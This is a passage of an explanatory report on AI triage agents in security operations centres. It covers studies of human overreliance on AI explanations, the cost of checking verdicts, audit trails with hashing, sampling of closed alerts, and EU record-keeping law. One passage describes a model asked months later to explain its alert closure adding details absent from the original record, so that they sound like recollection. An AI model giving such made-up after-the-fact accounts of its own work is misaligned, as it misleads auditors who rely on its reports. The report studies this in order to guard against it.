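| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers but reduced agreement with wrong ones.

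A triage justification usually contains both a rationale and citations, as in the last row. Compared with showing only the answer, this combination raised agreement with right answers by 12.7 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by only 1.3. Sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, so in this experiment adding an explanation removed most of the protection that sources gave.

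Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. An analyst affected the same way could close an alert without asking about the change calendar.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. People who opened at least one source gave the right answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those who opened none. They also took longer, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. Participants chose whether to open links, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people opening more of them.

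People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. In one contradictory explanation, Theta put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planned them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

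A rationale for WS-14 that said "scheduled maintenance, although the change calendar has no entry" would give an analyst a similar warning.

The percentages themselves probably don't apply to a SOC. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which raises agreement with wrong answers. The participants were not experts and had little at stake. The study's sources were mostly accurate and addressed the question directly, while a cited log record may not show what caused an alert.

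### When an explanation reduces overreliance

Many earlier experiments found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task alone. For example, a person checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer has to read the passage anyway, so many people accept the answer without checking the explanation.

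Five experiments with 731 people tested this idea. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted a path to the exit it suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- **Harder tasks.** On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance.
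- **Explanations that are easier to check.** A list of written directions ("left, up, right") on medium mazes didn't reduce overreliance. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced it more.
- **Higher rewards.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

In the last experiment, people also placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand. The researchers conclude that overreliance depends partly on how much effort people choose to put in.

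Triage can resemble the largest maze, since a fresh investigation takes many searches and a single record may be quick to read. But a highlighted path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, while few log records prove that an alert is benign. An easy check helps only if it could expose a wrong verdict. On WS-14, an analyst can check r1 in seconds, but it can't rule out an attack. Opening the result of q4 takes no longer, and because the result is empty, it shows that the maintenance claim is unsupported.

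### The cost of checking, in minutes

An explanation saves review time only if checking it costs less than investigating the alert afresh. Sometimes the check will fail to settle the matter, and the analyst will have to do the full investigation as well. Let $f$ be the minutes for a fresh investigation, $c$ the minutes for checking the explanation, and $q$ the share of alerts that the check leaves unsettled. Checking saves time on average when

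$$c + qf < f, \quad\text{or}\quad c < (1-q)f .$$

Suppose a fresh investigation of an alert like WS-14 takes 12 minutes and a check leaves one alert in four unsettled. All figures in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Minutes to check | Average total, including fresh investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim beside its stored record or search result | 2 | 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 5 |
| Links to searches that the analyst has to rerun | 6 | 6 + 0.25 × 12 = 9 |
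| Long report without citations | 11 | 11 + 0.25 × 12 = 14 |

The limit is 9 minutes of checking. Using the long report takes the analyst 2 minutes longer than ignoring it, even though reading it is faster than investigating from scratch.

Measured times for real tickets are scarce. In the earlier test of the companion, Banstola and colleagues handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They report an average saving of about 40%. But whoever handles a ticket for the second time already knows what is in it, and the order made a large difference:

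| Order | By hand | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (four tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Companion first (four tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

Only the first attempts are free of this advantage. They averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the companion, or 37% less. However, the two averages come from different tickets, and the people who built the companion handled all of them. The companion times also don't separate waiting for the agent from checking its report.

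An analyst has a third option besides checking the explanation and starting afresh, which is to accept the verdict. Suppose that takes half a minute. Even the best explanation in the invented example then costs 4.5 minutes more to check than to accept. If one dismissal in 50 is wrong and checking catches four out of five of these errors, the SOC has to check 62.5 dismissals to catch one:

$$\frac{1}{0.02 \times 0.8} \times 4.5 \approx 281 \text{ minutes}.$$

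That is less than five hours of work, which most organizations would gladly spend to find an attack. If only one dismissal in 1,000 is wrong, the figure rises to about 94 hours. The analyst spends those hours on checks that nearly always confirm the verdict, while the organization suffers most of the harm from a missed attack. An analyst with a long queue therefore has good reason to accept verdicts unchecked, even without trusting the agent too much.

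### Remedies

Requiring analysts to decide before they read an explanation is the most direct way to keep it from swaying them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with related measures, called cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait before an explanation appeared. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so analysts' satisfaction is a poor guide when a SOC chooses an interface.

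A full independent judgment takes the analyst as long as a fresh investigation, 12 minutes, which removes the time saving. A SOC could instead require one for a random sample of dismissals. Sampling one in 20 would add an average of 0.6 minutes per dismissal. The analyst's verdict may also be wrong, as the baseline of 83% suggests, so a disagreement should lead to further investigation rather than count as an error by the agent. Analysts should record their reason as well as their verdict, because they and the agent can reach "benign" for different reasons.

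Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can anchor people to a prediction. An analyst who sees r1, r2, r3 and the empty calendar search before the verdict might form an opinion that "benign" hasn't influenced. Showing the evidence first takes little time, but none of these studies tested it. The agent would still choose which evidence to show, and a one-sided selection could lead the analyst to the same wrong verdict.

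The experiments give some support for making faults easy to see, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and easier checks reduced overreliance in the mazes. Triage software could run the citation checks and print a warning above the rationale for each claim that fails, such as "Scheduled maintenance: q4 returned no results". This looks like the most promising remedy because it shortens the check and directs the analyst to the weak claim. However, analysts might take the absence of a warning as proof that a verdict is right.

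The interviewees in *Too Much to Trust?* wanted short explanations with details on request, which would suit a busy tier-1 analyst. But analysts may never open the details, like the 189 people who never opened a source. The short explanation should therefore include the strongest evidence against the verdict, even if that makes it less tidy.

Screenshots captured as evidence make a lookup quicker to confirm, and the university's analysts clearly valued them. It is unknown whether they help analysts catch wrong verdicts. They would be most useful next to the claim they support, with the machine and time of the search visible, so that an analyst can notice if the lookup was for the wrong thing.

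A SOC could compare these remedies in its own review queue. It would mix attacks that the agent dismissed during exercises with ordinary dismissals, and randomly assign each alert to a display. It should count the wrong dismissals that analysts catch, the correct ones they reopen, and the minutes they spend, because counting only the catches would favor a display that makes analysts distrust every dismissal.

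## Using the record in later audits

An auditor who opens a closed alert months later has to work out what the triage agent received, what it did, who approved the verdict, and whether the verdict was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. By then the analysts may have left and the provider may have withdrawn the model, so the auditor depends on what the software stored.

### WS-14 eight months later

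Suppose the agent closed the WS-14 alert on 1 October 2026. In June 2027, investigators find that an intruder had controlled the management server since September and used it to run the encoded command. They also learn that a threat-intelligence service has listed 203.0.113.20 as an attacker's address since January 2027. A good record would let the auditor answer as follows.

| Question | Answer from the record |
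|---|---|
| What did the agent receive? | The alert, r1, r3, five of 300 outbound connections (including r2), and an empty result for q4 |
| What did it do? | It ran four searches and returned "Benign, scheduled maintenance, confidence 0.92" |
| Who approved the verdict? | No analyst read it. A rule closed every benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9, and the SOC's manager had set that rule in August |
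| Was the verdict reasonable? | No, because nothing the agent received showed scheduled maintenance |

Hindsight can distort the last answer, so the auditor has to leave out the breach and the January listing, which were not known in October. The remaining evidence is still enough to conclude that the verdict should have been "undecided".

If the change calendar had listed a software update on WS-14 at 02:00, closing the alert would have been reasonable even though an attack caused it. The auditor would then look for the fault in the management server's protection rather than in the triage agent.

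### What the record has to contain

Each item below settles a question that the auditor couldn't answer from the others.

| Item to store | Question it settles for WS-14 |
|---|---|
| Alert as received | Was the severity label already "low", or did somebody change it later? |
| Instructions and tool definitions | Did the agent have instructions to treat an empty search as inconclusive? |
| Model version and settings | Which other dismissals came from the same setup? |
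| Every query with its returned result | Which five of the 300 connections did the model receive? |
| Failed calls | Did q4 find no entries, or did the calendar refuse access? |
| Citation bindings | Which record did "r1" refer to in this run? |
| Final text | Did the agent write "scheduled maintenance" or "probably maintenance"? |
| Human edits and approvals | Who or what closed the alert, when, and under which rule? |

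The SOC needs the provider's dated version identifier for the model, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product name. It also needs settings such as the randomness of the output and the maximum number of searches. The instructions have to include everything the software added to the prompt that night. In Microsoft's product, for example, this could include lessons from analysts' earlier corrections.

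The record should include query results because the same query can return different results later. It should also include the bindings, because a reader without them tends to guess, as the models tested by Yun and colleagues did. The agent's draft and the analyst's final version should be kept separately. Analysts at the university SOC often filed the companion's draft nearly unchanged, so the filed text alone rarely shows who wrote a particular claim.

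### Hashes and append-only storage

After a breach, people have a motive to alter the record in their favor. Hashing the record makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short checksum of the data, and with a function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data that produces the same hash.

A log can link its entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

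Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Changing one entry changes its hash and every later hash. Append-only storage, like AIDA's ledger, adds a second protection by blocking changes and deletions.

Neither protection is complete if one administrator controls the whole system, because they could replace the storage, alter an entry and recalculate all the hashes. The SOC should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a party outside its control, such as a customer or a timestamping service. Suppose the customer received a hash in October that covers the WS-14 alert. If somebody later changes the result of q4 from "no results" to "patching, all workstations", the recalculated hash won't match the customer's copy.

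A match proves that the entries haven't changed since the customer received the hash, but not that they were true when the software wrote them. If the calendar had refused access and the software had recorded "no results", the hash would still match. A match also can't reveal a search that the software never logged.

### Rerunning the agent

Giving the same alert to the agent again produces a new investigation, so an auditor can't rely on it to fill gaps in the original record. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different searches and a different verdict. Turning the randomness off helps, as it did in Canale's test, but the output can still differ because servers process many requests together and small rounding differences can change which word comes next.

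Over eight months, changes to the system are the larger problem. Providers update hosted models and eventually retire them. Choi could recompute the labels from withdrawn models only because a fixed formula had produced them from stored claims. The SOC may also have rewritten its instructions, and the SIEM may have deleted the logs. An organization that runs its own copy of a model can keep that copy, but the instructions may still change and the logs may still be deleted.

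Suppose the auditor reruns WS-14 on the saved search results 20 times and gets "benign" 18 times. The result is evidence that the current setup would probably repeat the mistake, and changing the severity label or the parent process between runs could help find the cause. But the reruns don't show what happened in October. If the stored verdict had been missing, 18 out of 20 wouldn't establish that it was "benign".

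### Asking for an explanation afterward

The auditor could also paste the record into the model and ask why it closed the alert. The model would generate a new answer with no memory of the October run, from a prompt that now contains the finished verdict and perhaps news of the breach. The answer might include the claim that WS-14 belonged to a weekly patching group. If the October record mentions no such group, the model has added that detail, even though it sounds like a recollection. Asking in the original conversation would give the model its earlier text, but not the calculations that led to the verdict.

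A later explanation can still help the auditor find things to check, such as a record that seems to contradict the verdict. The SOC should store the explanation with its own date, model version and prompt, and never attach it to the alert as if it were the original rationale. An analyst who explains a decision eight months later may also be constructing a reason, so a note written at the time is better evidence.

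### Random samples of closed alerts

An audit that starts from a known breach examines only one dismissal. To estimate how many other dismissals were wrong, the SOC needs reviewers to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts. It should draw the sample while the logs still exist, and reviewers should reach their own verdict before they read the agent's.

Suppose the agent closed 10,000 alerts and reviewers find no missed attack in a random sample of 300. If a share $p$ of closures were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

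$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, or about 100 missed attacks in 10,000 closures. For a sample with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every missed attack. If they recognize only four out of five, the limit rises to about 1.24%, or 124 missed attacks. Reviewers who only reread the agent's evidence could recognize far fewer, because they would miss any attack whose traces the agent did not retrieve.

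When attacks are rare, a clean sample is even less reassuring than the limit suggests. At the supercomputing center's rate of about 0.01%, 10,000 alerts would include about one from a successful attack. An agent that closed them all would miss it, and a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. Auditors therefore need to test the agent on known attacks as well as review random samples.

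### Why low-confidence samples mislead

Reviewing only the closures with the lowest confidence scores looks efficient, but the result doesn't apply to the rest. Two invented agents show how it can mislead in either direction:

| Closures | Number | Missed attacks, agent A | Missed attacks, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 9,000 | 45 | 180 |
| Confidence below 0.9 | 1,000 | 30 | 2 |
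| All | 10,000 | 75 | 182 |

For agent A, a sample of 300 low-confidence closures would contain about nine missed attacks, or 3%. Applying that rate to all closures would give an estimate of 300 missed attacks, four times the true number. For agent B, a sample of the same kind would have about an even chance of containing no missed attacks. If it contained none, the SOC might conclude that agent B had missed at most 100 attacks, when it had missed 182.

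Agent B's pattern is plausible, since Canale's simulation also produced wrong dismissals with high stated confidence. The WS-14 verdict had a confidence of 0.92, so a sample of low-confidence verdicts would have missed it too.

The SOC can still give extra attention to low scores if it also samples the high ones and weights each group by its size. With $N_g$ closures in group $g$, $n_g$ of them reviewed and $x_g$ found to be wrong, the estimated error rate is

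$$\hat{p} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N} \cdot \frac{x_g}{n_g}.$$

Suppose reviewers check 150 of agent A's closures from each group and find one missed attack among the high scores and four among the low ones. The estimated miss rate is 0.9 × 1/150 + 0.1 × 4/150, or about 0.87%, which is 87 missed attacks. This is close to the true 75, but with so few errors it could easily have been further off. The same method works for other groups, such as dismissals that rest only on empty searches.

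### Whether the EU AI Act covers triage

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classifies as high-risk, but SOC triage mostly falls outside that category. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's preamble, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to systems that help detect unauthorized access or suspicious email addresses.

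The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance describes a system very similar to a triage agent. The system monitors a power grid's network traffic, alerts security staff to possible intrusions, and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. The Commission does not classify it as high-risk. The classification is less clear for an agent that also monitors how the grid is running. The guidance classifies one anomaly detector as high-risk because it supports decisions on matters such as shutdowns, but not another whose findings a human operator checks.

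Alerts about employees are more likely to bring a triage system into the high-risk category. Annex III also covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, these systems can undermine data protection and privacy. An ordinary triage agent doesn't become such a system just by reading the 01:58 logon on WS-14, but a product designed to identify disloyal employees might be one.

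Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement in a decision doesn't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category. A restriction in the terms of use doesn't either, if the vendor's marketing promotes a high-risk use. The Commission had not yet adopted the final guidelines as of the article's date, 20 November 2026.

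### What the Act would require

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on camera footage. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A triage log could therefore meet the general requirement without including the instructions or the bindings.

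Article 19 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period. Six months would have been too short for WS-14, because the SOC could have deleted the record on 1 April 2027, two months before anyone found the breach.

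None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

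Two other changes in the Omnibus could affect triage vendors. It adds that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft guidelines date from May, before this change, so vendors that serve hospitals or power companies should check the final version. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order certain companies to retain data it needs to check compliance. This power can apply to a vendor that builds a triage agent on its own general-purpose model, but usually not to the SOC that buys the agent.

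### NIS2, DORA and standards for evidence

Two other EU laws are more likely to affect a SOC's records, because they cover security incidents whether or not AI was involved. NIS2, a 2022 directive, applies to organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must describe the incident's severity and impact, and the threat or root cause that probably triggered it.

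If WS-14 belonged to such an organization, the record of the October alert would help establish how the intrusion began and when anyone became aware of it. A 2024 implementing regulation adds more detailed rules for several kinds of provider, including the managed security providers that run SOCs for other companies. All these providers must keep logs for a period set in advance and protect them from unauthorized changes.

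The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to record all incidents affecting their information technology, as well as significant cyber threats. After a major incident that disrupts its core activities, a firm must review, among other things, how promptly it responded to security alerts and how well it escalated the incident. Such a review should find wrongly dismissed alerts, but without an evidence trail the firm could report only that the agent had closed them.

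Neither law specifies what a triage agent's rationale or evidence trail must contain. Changes to NIS2 and EU data protection law are also under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

Technical standards give more practical help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2006 guide to log management, SP 800-92, recommends deciding in advance how long to keep each kind of log and using hashes to check archived logs. ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on identifying, collecting and preserving digital evidence, calls for a record of who handled the evidence and when (the chain of custody) and for methods whose results another examiner can repeat. Rerunning a hosted model isn't guaranteed to give the same result, but an examiner can repeat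 the citation checks on a stored record, and those performed by code should give the same result each time.

In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically by comparing hash values. The opposing party can still argue that the original was wrong.

### Storage, personal data and disclosure

The text of the investigations is cheap to keep. The multi-agent CORTEX system uses 23,600 tokens per alert, or roughly 94 kilobytes at four characters per token, so a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would collect about 35 gigabytes a year. Keeping every raw log costs far more, which is a good reason to store with each alert the results the agent received instead of relying on the SIEM to retain everything.

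Personal data creates a harder conflict. Record r3 shows that at 01:58 a particular employee was at work or somebody else was using their account. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), network security is a legitimate reason to process such data, but organizations must delete personal data they no longer need. The SOC must therefore justify how long it keeps the records, restrict who can open them, and avoid copying whole mailboxes into the trail when one message is enough.

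The SOC can keep an append-only log and still delete records when their retention period ends. The log stores only hashes in a permanent chain, and the records themselves sit in ordinary storage, so the SOC can still verify the rest of the chain after deleting them. It should add a long random value to each record before hashing and delete that value along with the record. Otherwise somebody could hash a list of employee names and see which one matches.

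A detailed record can also become evidence against the organization that kept it. In 2020, a US federal court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing the bank, although the bank argued that the report had been prepared for the lawsuit. A triage record would probably be even harder to withhold, because a SOC creates it in its daily work. The record for WS-14 would show that the search for maintenance returned nothing and that the software closed the alert anyway.

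An organization that kept less for this reason would be unable to defend its reasonable dismissals, such as one that relied on a genuine calendar entry for software updates that night. An organization that expects a lawsuit in the US also has to preserve relevant electronic records, and courts can penalize it for losing them. It then has to stop routine deletion for the alerts concerned.
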